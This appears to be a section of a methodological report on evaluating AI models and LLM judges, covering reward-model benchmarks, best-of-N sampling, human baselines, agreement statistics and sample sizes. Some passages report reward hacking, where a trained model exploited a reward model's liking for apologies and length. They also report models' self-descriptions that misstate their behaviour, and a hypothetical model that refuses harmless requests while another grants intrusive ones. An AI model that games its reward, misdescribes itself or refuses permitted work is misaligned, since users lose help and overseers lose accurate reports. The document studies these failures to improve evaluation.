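*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) used such reversals in an audit of AI models that stand in for survey respondents. Some statements expressed an attitude and others its opposite, so a consistent respondent should answer them differently. Every model's answers to the two kinds of statement differed less than people's did. The average answers differed by 2.00 for people and by 0.21 for one of the models.

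### When a moderate position hides strong ones

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had 43 language models vote on 1,221 bills as members of Congress, rule on cases as Supreme Court justices, and answer 46 questions from a national survey as American voters. The researchers then placed the models on the same scales as real legislators, justices and voters.

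Many earlier studies had described language models as moderate or slightly left-leaning. Aldahoul and colleagues found that this apparent moderation was mostly an average of strong positions on different subjects. A model might be to the left of strong Democrats on one subject and to the right of strong Republicans on another. Many voters are inconsistent too, and most of the models were about as inconsistent as the median voter.

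An average residual can also miss this pattern. Suppose a model is at 2 on immigration and −2 on health care, but an evaluator places it at 0 on a single scale. If every item has a cutpoint of 0 and a discrimination of 2, the evaluator expects the model to say yes half the time. Every answer then has a squared residual of 1, so the fit looks perfect, even though the model says yes to 98 percent of the immigration items and 2 percent of the health care items. The evaluator would see this only by grouping the answers by subject.

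*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* offers a method for when nobody knows the groups in advance. It places each AI model and each item on a map, and the distance between them affects the probability of a correct answer. Two models with the same overall score can therefore have different strengths. The study uses the method for right and wrong answers, but it could also be used for preferences.

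### Where the comparison with governments fails

Governments vote strategically. Some sell their votes for aid, as Heraty and Kilby's review describes, and others follow their allies. Hu, Monroe and Monroe argue that the preferences states reveal in a vote also depend on its procedural context, according to UC Merced's *Using Committee Amendments to Improve Estimates of State Foreign Policy Preferences* (2024). A state's ideal point therefore combines what its government wants with what it gains by voting a certain way, whereas a language model reading a resolution receives no aid and has no allies to please.

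This makes it risky to infer shared reasons from a shared position. In December 2024, the Assembly adopted a resolution on ending rural poverty by 129 votes to 52, with one abstention. China, Russia and all four of Chupilkin's models supported it, while the United States opposed it. The text calls ending poverty indispensable, but also includes provisions on aid, technology transfer and international financial institutions. Chupilkin suggests that the models' votes reflect the widely shared aim, while governments vote on the whole package. If so, a model could end up near Russia on the scale because it supports ending poverty.

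A model's answer can also change each time someone asks, unlike a state's single recorded vote on a resolution. Chupilkin collected only one answer per resolution, with settings that allowed random variation. Over thousands of resolutions, much of this randomness cancels out. A change in wording is a bigger problem because it can push every answer in the same direction. For example, a new prompt might make a model more agreeable, adding 1 to a(θ − b) on every item. If every item has a discrimination (a) of 2, the model's estimated position (θ) rises by 0.5, however many items the evaluator uses.

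Aldahoul and colleagues describe their results as positions that a model expresses in a given role, because a language model has no single ideology independent of its instructions. Their main conclusions broadly held when they changed or removed the roles. Repeated answers were also very consistent, but the researchers had chosen settings that minimize randomness.

An evaluator can measure both kinds of variation by repeating the test. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave each model a 62-item political questionnaire four times in each of three languages, for a total of 744 answers per model. Differences between runs in the same language show the effect of chance. If answers differ more between languages than between those runs, the language also has an effect.

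Knowing who supports a proposal can matter even more than its wording. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) asked models to rate economic and security policies that different countries endorsed. One model's approval of the economic policy was 27.5 points lower when the endorser was China instead of the United States, and 48.5 points lower when it was Russia. Delegates in the General Assembly know who proposed a draft and often how others will vote. Chupilkin's prompt left out the votes and told the models to consider only the content, so a model that votes like Russia under that prompt might vote very differently if it knew which resolutions Russia had supported.

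## Does high agreement on a test predict how a model will behave elsewhere?

Suppose a scorer judges 99 percent of a chatbot's replies correctly but ranks the other 1 percent, which are bad, above every good one. Given two random replies, it still picks the better one about 98 percent of the time, which would be an excellent result for a reward model.

A developer then has the chatbot write 100 replies to each request and sends the user the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-N sampling. One bad reply among the 100 is enough to win. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent:

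| Replies to choose from | Chance that the scorer picks a bad one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 4 | 4% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

A scorer with a much lower agreement rate can be far better at picking the best reply. Suppose a scorer orders the best 10 percent of replies correctly and places them above the rest, but orders the rest at random. It gets only 59.5 percent of random pairs right. But a random sample of 100 replies almost always includes at least one from the best 10 percent, so the scorer nearly always picks the best reply in the sample.

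Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured this kind of failure in *From Curiosity to Caution*. A small Llama model wrote up to 512 answers to each problem, and a reward model chose one. As the number of answers to grade-school mathematics problems grew, the share of chosen answers that were correct peaked at 79.3 percent, then fell to 71.5 percent at 512 answers. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 percent. A larger set of answers contains more unusual ones, which the reward model is worse at scoring. Subtracting a penalty for unusual answers from each score raised accuracy on the mathematics problems to 81.1 percent at 512 answers. The study used one language model and mainly one small reward model, so accuracy may fall less with stronger models.

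### Why training is different

Training a model on a scorer's ratings also favors high-scoring replies, but how likely each reply was before training matters more. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an idealized formula in which training multiplies each reply's probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller β lets the model move further from its original behavior.

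Suppose the bad replies all score 5β higher than the good ones. Training then multiplies their odds by e⁵, or 148. Bad replies that started as 1 percent of all replies would become 60 percent, while bad replies that started as one in a million would become only about 0.015 percent. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for the gradual updates developers use in practice. Over a limited period of training, errors on sufficiently improbable replies have almost no effect.

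Among replies that are common enough to matter, errors near the top do the most damage. Suppose true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1. The formula gives these results for three scorers:

| Scorer | Random pairs ranked correctly | Average quality after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks everything correctly | 100% | 0.90 |
| Reverses the order of the worst half | 75% | 0.90 |
| Reverses the order of the best half | 75% | 0.60 |

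The last two scorers have the same accuracy, but training a model with one works as well as training it with a perfect scorer, while the other gives only a quarter of that improvement over the starting average quality of 0.50.

### Does a more accurate reward model train a better model?

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse language models when used in training. Later studies have found that whether a higher score predicts a better trained model depends on how developers use the reward model and which model they train with it.

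*RewardBench 2* compared the two uses. When 113 reward models each chose the best of 16 replies, their benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen replies. The researchers then used 17 reward models to train the same language model, which had an average score of 54.1 on a set of other tests before training:

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Language model's score after training |
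|---|---|---|
| 9 with the same lineage as the language model and similar prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| 3 made deliberately bad | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| 5 with a different lineage or different prompts | 65.6 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, improved the language model by only 0.4 points. The best result, 60.7, came from a reward model that had scored 55.6 on the benchmark. In the first group, a difference of almost 19 points on the benchmark made practically no difference to training.

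The published scores for all 17 reward models correlate at 0.72 with the training results. Without the three deliberately bad models, the correlation is −0.72. So the benchmark can identify a terrible reward model, but among the 14 decent ones, higher scores tended to go with worse results, mostly because the top scorers came from a different lineage.

A reward model's accuracy doesn't measure how far apart its scores are. If one reward model scores three replies 0, 0.5 and 1, and another scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, both rank the replies identically. But training adjusts the probability of each reply according to how far its score is from the average, so the second reward model barely changes the language model. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that, for this reason, even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a language model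 extremely slowly.

They also tested six reward models, using a separate, high-quality reward model in place of human judges to define true quality. The table shows how well each property predicted the gain in true quality after one pass through the training prompts:

| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the gain |
|---|---|
| Variance of its scores | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the language model's own replies | −0.28 |
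| Accuracy on replies from an existing dataset | −0.51 |
| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.94 |

The negative correlations don't mean that accuracy is harmful. The researchers built one of the six reward models to rank every pair correctly while barely separating the scores, and they note that the relationship varies with the reward models chosen. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, because the language model has more time to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

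Shang and colleagues tried to improve the accuracy measure. Their version ignores a wrong ranking if the worse reply still scores below the average for the language model's own replies, since training will usually make such a reply less likely. In tests with 13 reward models and four language models, it usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative.

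A benchmark may predict behavior better if it resembles the intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained a language model with 17 reward models on multilingual prompts. Scores on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10 percent of the variation in the results, while those on the paper's own cultural benchmark explained more than 60 percent. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its benchmark predicts results better than others do. Each paper evaluated its own benchmark, so independent tests would be stronger evidence.

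Another approach is to judge a reward model by where it does worst. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites a finding that this predicts training results better than average performance does.

### Can two judges agree for different reasons?

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two reward models that explain each choice in writing before making it. Their accuracy was nearly identical on three benchmarks, but the researchers also checked how often a correct choice came with a poor explanation:

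| Benchmark | Accuracy: Qwen3-14B | Accuracy: RRM-32B | Poor explanations: Qwen3-14B | Poor explanations: RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

In one example of a poor explanation, a user says a presentation went terribly. A reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a clinical one, but its stated reason is that the sympathetic reply has bullet points.

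The same language model kept improving when trained with rewards from Qwen3-14B, but its performance collapsed with rewards from RRM-32B. Across the reward models that Lai and colleagues compared, accuracy correlated with training results at only 0.22 to 0.38, while the share of choices with both the right answer and a sound explanation correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. However, they compared only a handful of reward models, whose accuracy on HelpSteer3 ranged from about 73 to 76 percent, so narrow a range that accuracy was unlikely to predict much.

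A written explanation may also not be the real reason for a choice. An evaluator can test for the reason more directly by changing one feature of a reply at a time. Suppose a person always prefers the warmer reply and a scorer always prefers the longer one. If the warmer reply is also longer in 90 percent of pairs, they agree 90 percent of the time. Edited pairs separate them:

| Pair | Person picks | Scorer picks |
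|---|---|---|
| Warm and long, or cold and short | Warm | Warm |
| Warm and short, or cold and long | Warm | Cold |
| Same tone, but one is padded | Either | Padded |
| Same length, but one is warmer | Warmer | Either |

The evaluator should show the edited pairs to people too, because people may also prefer longer replies. If padding changes 5 percent of people's choices and 40 percent of the scorer's, length affects the scorer much more. Changing only one feature is hard, because making a reply warmer may also make it sound less certain.

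In the editing test of LLM judges mentioned earlier, Chen and colleagues had human annotators decide whether each edit changed the correct verdict. Some edits made a scientific claim broader, for instance by changing "in this basin" to "in all basins". Others made it more certain, for instance by deleting "may". All seven LLM judges detected the broader claims more often than the more certain ones, by an average of 12 percentage points. A judge can therefore seem more sensitive to exaggeration than it is if the test contains mostly broadened claims.

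Ordinary test sets may not reveal such differences, because shallow cues often predict the right answer. Chen and colleagues found that a simple predictor using only the surface form of the replies matched 67.4 percent of the human votes in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons. Controlling for one cue can create another. RewardBench limited the length of its preferred replies so that a bias toward long replies wouldn't help, but picking the shorter reply then gave the right answer in 59.7 percent of pairs.

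Training can teach a language model to rely on a superficial feature that its reward model scores highly. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. The language model kept apologizing to get those scores until training collapsed. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make replies longer, while training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable.

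### Do models do what they say?

A model that answers a survey the way people do may not act the way they do. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested how well models' descriptions of their own habits match their behavior.

The 25 models came from 17 developers. Each model answered 300 questions about its typical behavior, such as whether it adds disclaimers nobody asked for, and answered each question 30 times. Contreras used the answers to build scales for five traits. The models then replied to 20 ordinary prompts, five times each, which produced 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these replies for the same five traits. Three LLM judges rated the full set, except that no judge rated replies from its own developer's models.

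Contreras averaged the scores for each model and calculated the correlations across the 25 models:

| Trait | Self-description and people | Self-description and LLM judges | People and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
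| **Average** | **0.09** | **0.13** | **0.51** |

People and LLM judges broadly agreed about which models were more guarded, but the models' descriptions of themselves didn't predict those ratings. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The models' self-descriptions correlated most with people's ratings on verbosity, but even that correlation's margin of error included zero, and models that described themselves as verbose didn't reliably write more words.

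On responsiveness, the self-descriptions matched the LLM judges' ratings much better than they matched people's ratings. An evaluator who checked them only against LLM judges would have thought they were fairly accurate.

The study measured self-described habits, so it offers only indirect evidence of values or opinions. Twenty prompts may also give models too few chances to show a trait. Some of the gap may come from the question format, because models' answers to direct statements were unrelated to their answers to short scenarios about the same tendencies (average correlation −0.07). Contreras cites an earlier study in which the model Mixtral scored 2 out of 5 for extraversion on a personality questionnaire but 5 out of 5 when it chose how to act in a described situation.

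### Why averages can agree when single judgments don't

People in the study often disagreed about individual replies, with agreement of only 0.18 to 0.43, depending on the trait, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The models' average ratings were more reliable, at 0.31 to 0.62. Low reliability limits how high any correlation can go, but Contreras calculates that self-descriptions could still have reached correlations of 0.55 to 0.78 with people's ratings.

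Averaging ratings can raise the correlation because random errors partly cancel out. Suppose two single ratings of a model have a correlation of 0.10, because most of the variation comes from the particular reply and rater. The median model in the study had 37 human ratings. If the errors are independent, two averages of 37 ratings each would have a correlation of 37 × 0.10 / (1 + 36 × 0.10) = 0.80.

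Two judges' averages can match perfectly even if the judges never flag the same case. Suppose a person and an LLM judge each read 100 replies from each of three models and flag the harmful ones. Both flag 10 from the first model, 20 from the second and 30 from the third, but never the same reply. The correlation between their totals is 1. The LLM judge's totals would correctly show which model the person objects to most often, but a filter based on its flags would block none of the replies the person objects to.

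Conversely, a judge might agree with people on 95 percent of single replies but consistently favor one developer's models in the other 5 percent. If the models are close in quality, this bias could put the wrong one first.

### Should serious items count for more?

If a few errors cause most of the harm, an evaluator could give them more weight. Developers already do something similar when they train models with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a reply to a medical question gets much more credit for recognizing an emergency than for mentioning the usual treatment. Its score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight of all criteria.

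The same formula works for agreement. Suppose a test has 990 routine items and 10 serious ones, such as messages from people in danger:

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Routine items matched | 940 | 980 |
| Serious items matched | 10 | 7 |
| Agreement with equal weights | 95.0% | 98.7% |
| Agreement if serious items count 10 times | 95.4% | 96.3% |
| Agreement if serious items count 20 times | 95.8% | 94.1% |

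When all items count equally, Model F scores higher because it has 40 more matches on routine items, even though it mishandled three people in danger. The two models tie when a serious item counts about 13 times as much as a routine one.

The objection to weighting is that it lets the evaluator decide the winner by choosing which items are serious and whether they count 10 times or 20. People who agree on every answer may still disagree about those choices. A developer could also pick the weights after seeing which ones favor its own model. The US State Department's list of important UN votes has the same problem, because it reflects what mattered to the United States.

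Weighting all errors equally is also a judgment, since it implies that a missed emergency is no worse than a disagreement about formatting, and few people would defend that. An evaluator can ask the people affected how serious each kind of error is, and they may not need to agree on an exact number. If they all set the weight well above 13, Model E is the better choice. If their answers range from 5 to 50, the ranking depends on whose answer the evaluator uses.

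Heavy weights also make the result less certain, because Model E's lead depends on only three items. An evaluator who plans to weight serious items heavily therefore needs many more of them.

Another option is to set a minimum for serious items, so that no number of routine matches can make up for failing them. Shang and colleagues found that partial credit can go wrong in training when they taught a small language model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, giving half credit for each sometimes led it to learn only the easy one, while giving credit only for following both could teach it both. With a minimum, the evaluator doesn't have to decide how many formatting errors equal one missed emergency, but still has to choose which items the minimum covers and how many failures to allow.

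## What should an evaluation report instead of one percentage?

When 70 percent of the items are consensus items, Model A's total is 83.6 percent and Model B's is 84.0, although A does far better on the consensus items and B on the contested ones. To let readers choose between such models, an evaluator can report seven things, in this order:

1. The population of situations that the items represent, and the rule for drawing them.
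2. The full table of answers, with a count for each combination of the model's answer and people's.
3. Agreement on consensus items and on contested items, with the number of items and the margin of error for each.
4. A human baseline for each group of items, with the person and the model facing the same target.
5. A chance-corrected index, and the reason for choosing it.
6. Each model's position on a scale built from people's answers, if enough people answered the same items.
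7. The most serious disagreements, item by item.

As with the item pool, the evaluator should choose the agreement statistic and the cutoff between consensus and contested items before seeing any scores. The plan for *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of AI-written reports on humanitarian emergencies, required LLM judges to reach "agreement" of at least 0.7 with a person but didn't specify the statistic. All four judges met the threshold when agreement was measured by the raw rate, but only one met it when kappa was used.

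### A report on Models A and B

Suppose a company randomly selects 1,000 of the requests its assistant received in March and asks five people whether the assistant should do what each user asked. The 700 requests on which all five give the same answer are consensus items, and the other 300 are contested items.

Six other people then answer the same requests. The evaluator holds out each of the six in turn and compares that person's answers and both models' answers with the majority answer of the other five, who form the panel. The invented figures below are averages over the six rounds. The people who judge the items are different from those who sorted them, which avoids the selection effect that can make an ordinary rater look superhuman.

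| Number of requests | Panel: yes | Panel: no |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: yes | 753 | 147 |
| Model A: no | 17 | 83 |
| Model B: yes | 642 | 32 |
| Model B: no | 128 | 198 |

Model A disagrees with the panel 164 times and Model B 160 times, but mostly in opposite directions. Model A grants 147 requests that the panel would refuse, while Model B refuses 128 that the panel would grant.

| | Model A | Model B | Held-out person |
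|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, all 1,000 items | 83.6% (± 2.3) | 84.0% (± 2.3) | 87.5% |
| Agreement, 700 consensus items | 98.0% (± 1.0) | 90.0% (± 2.2) | 98.0% |
| Agreement, 300 contested items | 50.0% (± 5.7) | 70.0% (± 5.2) | 63.0% |
| Pi, consensus items | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Pi, contested items | −0.19 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Position, from cautious to permissive | 1.1 | −0.2 | 0 on average |
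| Consensus refusals that the model granted | 12 of 80 | 2 of 80 | – |

On consensus items, Model A matches the panel as often as a person does, while Model B gets one in ten wrong. On contested items, Model A's agreement rate is 13 points below a person's and Model B's is 7 points above. Model B's higher rate may only mean that it sides with the majority more often than a person does.

The evaluator chose pi so that a difference in strictness would count as disagreement. On the contested items, Model A granted 135 of the 150 that the panel would grant and 135 of the 150 that the panel would refuse. Its answers are unrelated to the panel's, so kappa would be 0. Pi is lower because Model A granted far more items than the panel would.

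To estimate where each model falls among people, the company had 300 more people answer 50 of the contested requests. Model A scores as more permissive than about 86 percent of people (1.1 standard deviations above the mean), and Model B is close to the middle. But even a permissive person would be more willing to grant requests that most people would grant than requests that most would refuse. Model A says yes 90 percent of the time in both cases, so its score probably reflects a habit of saying yes.

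The last row could matter most to the company. The panel would refuse 80 of the consensus requests, and Model A granted 12 of them. Suppose four of those 12 were about how to read a partner's private messages. A reader who saw the requests might reject Model A despite its 98 percent agreement on consensus items. Model B granted only two of the 80, but it refused 68 harmless requests that the panel would grant. The better choice depends on how the company weighs those two kinds of error.

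The 70 percent consensus share comes from a random sample of requests, so it has a margin of error of about 3 points. That range includes the share at which Model A overtakes Model B, about 71 percent, so the company can't tell which model agrees with people more often across all its requests.

A list of disagreements can also expose bad questions. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026) had language models assess published studies with a 21-question checklist and compared the models' answers with an expert's. Average agreement on one yes-or-no question was about 10 percent, far below chance. The researchers used such disagreements to find ambiguous wording, and rewriting the questions raised both raw and chance-corrected agreement.

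### How many items are enough?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random sample from a much larger population. If a model agrees with people on a share p of n independent items, the 95 percent interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 300 contested items, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/300) = 5.7 points at 50 percent agreement and 5.2 points at 70 percent. Model A's true agreement on contested items is therefore probably between 44 and 56 percent, and Model B's between 65 and 75. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

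To detect a difference between two models, an evaluator needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/d²

Here d is the difference, and V is the variance across items of the gap between the two models' scores. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference.

Suppose two models agree with people on 60 and 65 percent of contested items. If their errors are unrelated, V is 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.4675, and the evaluator needs about 1,470 contested items. A random sample would need about 4,900 requests to include that many. But models often fail on the same items. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, V falls to 0.234 and about 730 contested items are enough, provided both models answer the same items and the evaluator compares their scores item by item.

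With 300 contested items, an evaluator could reliably detect a difference of 11 points or more between two models if their errors are unrelated, or 8 points or more if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. That is enough to distinguish Models A and B, which are 20 points apart, but not two models that are 5 points apart.

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) chose tasks on which its two LLM judges disagreed, because only those tasks can show which judge better matches human preferences. People sided with one judge on 63 percent of the disputed pairs, which was not significantly different from half. This method needs fewer human ratings, but the 63 percent does not measure how often people agree with that judge on ordinary items.

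Random variation in a model's answers adds noise too. In Miller's example with 198 questions, asking each one 10 times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller advises against reducing this noise by making the model's answers less random, because that changes the behavior under study.

### Why related items need to stay together

These formulas assume that the items are independent. Suppose the 300 contested requests came from 60 conversations, with five from each, and a model always got all five right or all five wrong. The 300 requests would then give only as much information as 60 independent ones, and the margin of error at 50 percent agreement would be 12.7 points instead of 5.7. Results on related items are usually less correlated than this, but the effect can still be large. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller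 found that the standard error was three times as large after accounting for the shared passages.

Shared annotators cause the same problem. If one of the six people is unusually strict, that strictness affects their answers to all 1,000 requests, and adding more requests won't average it out.

An evaluator can account for grouping by both conversation and annotator by resampling. A computer draws 60 conversations at random from the original 60, with repeats, and keeps all the requests in each. It draws annotators the same way and keeps all of each person's answers. It then recalculates the agreement rate, and repeats the process thousands of times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results. Drawing individual answers instead would break up the groups and make the interval too narrow.

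In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used 350 conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety. They simulated one model that answered like the raters and another with 30 percent of its answers changed at random. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.019 when they drew raters separately for each item, but 0.045 when they kept each rater's answers together. For social media comments rated in batches of 20, keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500.

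*TASTE*, the test of AI safety research proposals, has a similar limitation. Its 92 pairs come from only 50 proposals, and Baig and colleagues warn that the pairs are not fully independent. One proposal appeared in 40 of 166 pairs before they limited how often each could be used. The best model scored 60 percent, with a margin of error of 10 points that is probably too small because it treats the pairs as independent.

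If an LLM judge supplies the answers, the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions are further sources of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that ignoring these sources made standard errors 53 to 70 percent too small in tests of safety and ideology.

### What recent evaluations publish

Few evaluators publish everything on this list, but several have published parts of it. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) shows how useful a full table can be. One person labeled 105 chatbot responses, and the study compared these labels with an automated judge's:

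| Person's label | Judge's matches |
|---|---|
| Compliance | 35 of 38 |
| Refusal | 18 of 21 |
| Clarification | 14 of 15 |
| Safe help | 5 of 27 |
| Source isolation | 0 of 4 |

The total is 72 of 105, or 69 percent. This judge is good at recognizing three kinds of response and very poor at recognizing the other two, but the total alone would suggest that it is mediocre at all five. Because the study had only one human rater, it can't show whether a second person would have done any better on "safe help".

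*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable chatbot behavior, includes a human baseline. Its LLM judge agreed with individual annotators 86.7 percent of the time (kappa 0.71), and pairs of annotators agreed 88.9 percent of the time (kappa 0.76). Both figures measure agreement with a single person, so the baseline is fair. But the human figure comes from 90 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the judge could be as reliable as a person or clearly worse.

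Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, compared their LLM judges with the majority of five experts on 135 items each. The kappas were 0.82, 0.84 and 0.77, all within the range for pairs of experts. This favors the judges, because they were compared with a majority, which is steadier than the single expert each expert was compared with. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), which has LLMs judge research proposals, avoids this mismatch by also comparing individual reviewers with the panel.

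The mismatch matters less when people almost always agree. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how AI models respond to physical risks, compares LLM judges with two experts' final labels, but compares the experts with each other using their first answers. The experts' kappas on individual parts of the test were at least 0.97, so pooling removed little disagreement. The benchmark also reports 144 passes and 156 failures in its larger set of labels, which shows readers that the base rates were balanced.

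A baseline for human agreement is much less useful when it comes from different items. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) gives an interval of 85.6 to 96.9 percent for its LLM judge's agreement with experts on medical questions, and says this surpasses the 81 percent agreement between people in MT-Bench's chatbot comparisons. But the medical items may have been easier to judge.

Excluding some responses can also raise the agreement rate. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) reports that human reviewers agreed with its labels in 170 of 172 judgments (98.8 percent), after leaving out responses with no clear preference. If two reviewers each judged all 100 questions, this rule removed 28 judgments, and counting each of those as half an agreement would lower the rate to 92 percent. The reviewers also made their judgments after learning the outcome.

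*TASTE* describes its selection rules in unusual detail, so readers can see that its scores leave out the proposals that researchers found hard to compare.

Sometimes the human baseline is so low that an evaluation should stop. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two human annotators labeled 90 items with a kappa of only 0.17. The study concludes that such labels can't validate a judge, and proposes measuring human agreement before scoring any model.

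### The cost of a fuller report

The report on Models A and B needs 11 people to judge 1,000 requests each. The expert in van der Kuil and colleagues' study took about 20 minutes to answer the checklist's 21 questions, or roughly a minute per question. At that rate, 11,000 judgments would take about 183 hours. Expert comparisons take far longer each. For *TASTE*, four researchers rated and discussed the proposals for each of 45 prompts. By the study's schedule, this took about 90 hours of their time and produced 92 usable pairs.

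An evaluator can reduce this work from 11,000 judgments to 8,000. After the first five people have sorted the requests, the other six could judge all 300 contested requests but only a random 200 of the consensus ones. The evaluator would then have to weight those 200 more heavily when computing the total.

With a fixed budget, evaluators must also choose between rating more items and having more people rate each one. They commonly collect three to five ratings per item, but Pandita and colleagues found that comparing whole distributions of answers worked best with many more. In one case, 100 ratings on each of 10 conversations were enough to detect a model whose answers they had changed at random throughout. But 10 conversations could easily miss a model that goes wrong only on certain subjects.

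He and colleagues recommend publishing every individual rating so that other researchers can calculate their own baselines. To do this fully, researchers also need an ID for each rater that stays the same across items. The code summaries that He and colleagues reanalyzed each had three ratings but didn't show who gave them, so nobody could follow one person's ratings across summaries.

Such codes carry a privacy risk, especially if there are few annotators and colleagues might recognize their opinions. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting AI systems that retrieve documents, released 8,024 rows of human labels without names and kept identity-linked records private. Readers can still recalculate its agreement rate of 89.8 percent and kappa of 0.87. Baig and colleagues offer their data on request to AI safety researchers, which gives them more control over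 its use but makes it harder for others to check the results.

### When one summary figure is safe

A developer can release only one model as the default, and the same model doesn't always do best on all seven kinds of results. A longer report also gives developers more figures to choose from in their advertising. Comparing two equally good models on 20 independent subjects gives a 64 percent chance that at least one difference will look significant at the 5 percent level. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can correct for this, but a single figure chosen in advance is simpler and harder to manipulate.

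Totals can also be more reliable than the individual answers they add up. Van der Kuil and colleagues found that when the total included only the questions with high agreement, language models often ranked studies in much the same order as experts did, despite errors on individual questions. That may be good enough for deciding which studies to read first, but not whether a particular study meets a particular standard.

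A single percentage can give opposite failures the same score. In the editing test by Chen and colleagues, a judge that always changed its verdict and one that never did would both average 50 percent, though neither would be useful.

An evaluation can safely compare two models with a single figure if one does at least as well as the other in every group of items and on the serious cases, because that model then ranks first under any reasonable weighting. If each model does better in some groups, a single figure is safe only if the evaluator chose the weights in advance for a particular use, the margin of error is smaller than the difference between the models' scores, and both models meet a minimum standard on the serious cases.

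The same caution applies to Human-Ceiling Agreement, which scores a judge on a scale from random ratings to human ones. He et al. advise using it to rank two judges only if their intervals don't overlap. They also divide the distance between the random and human reference points by how much people disagree. This ratio was 2.30 for the content of Java code summaries but only 0.19 for code readability, where the scores were too uncertain to rank the judges fully.

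Models A and B don't meet the conditions for a single figure. Each leads in one group, and Model B's 0.4-point lead in the total has a margin of error of about 3 points if the two models' errors are unrelated. If the company had decided in advance to weight requests by how often users send them, it would have to report a tie.
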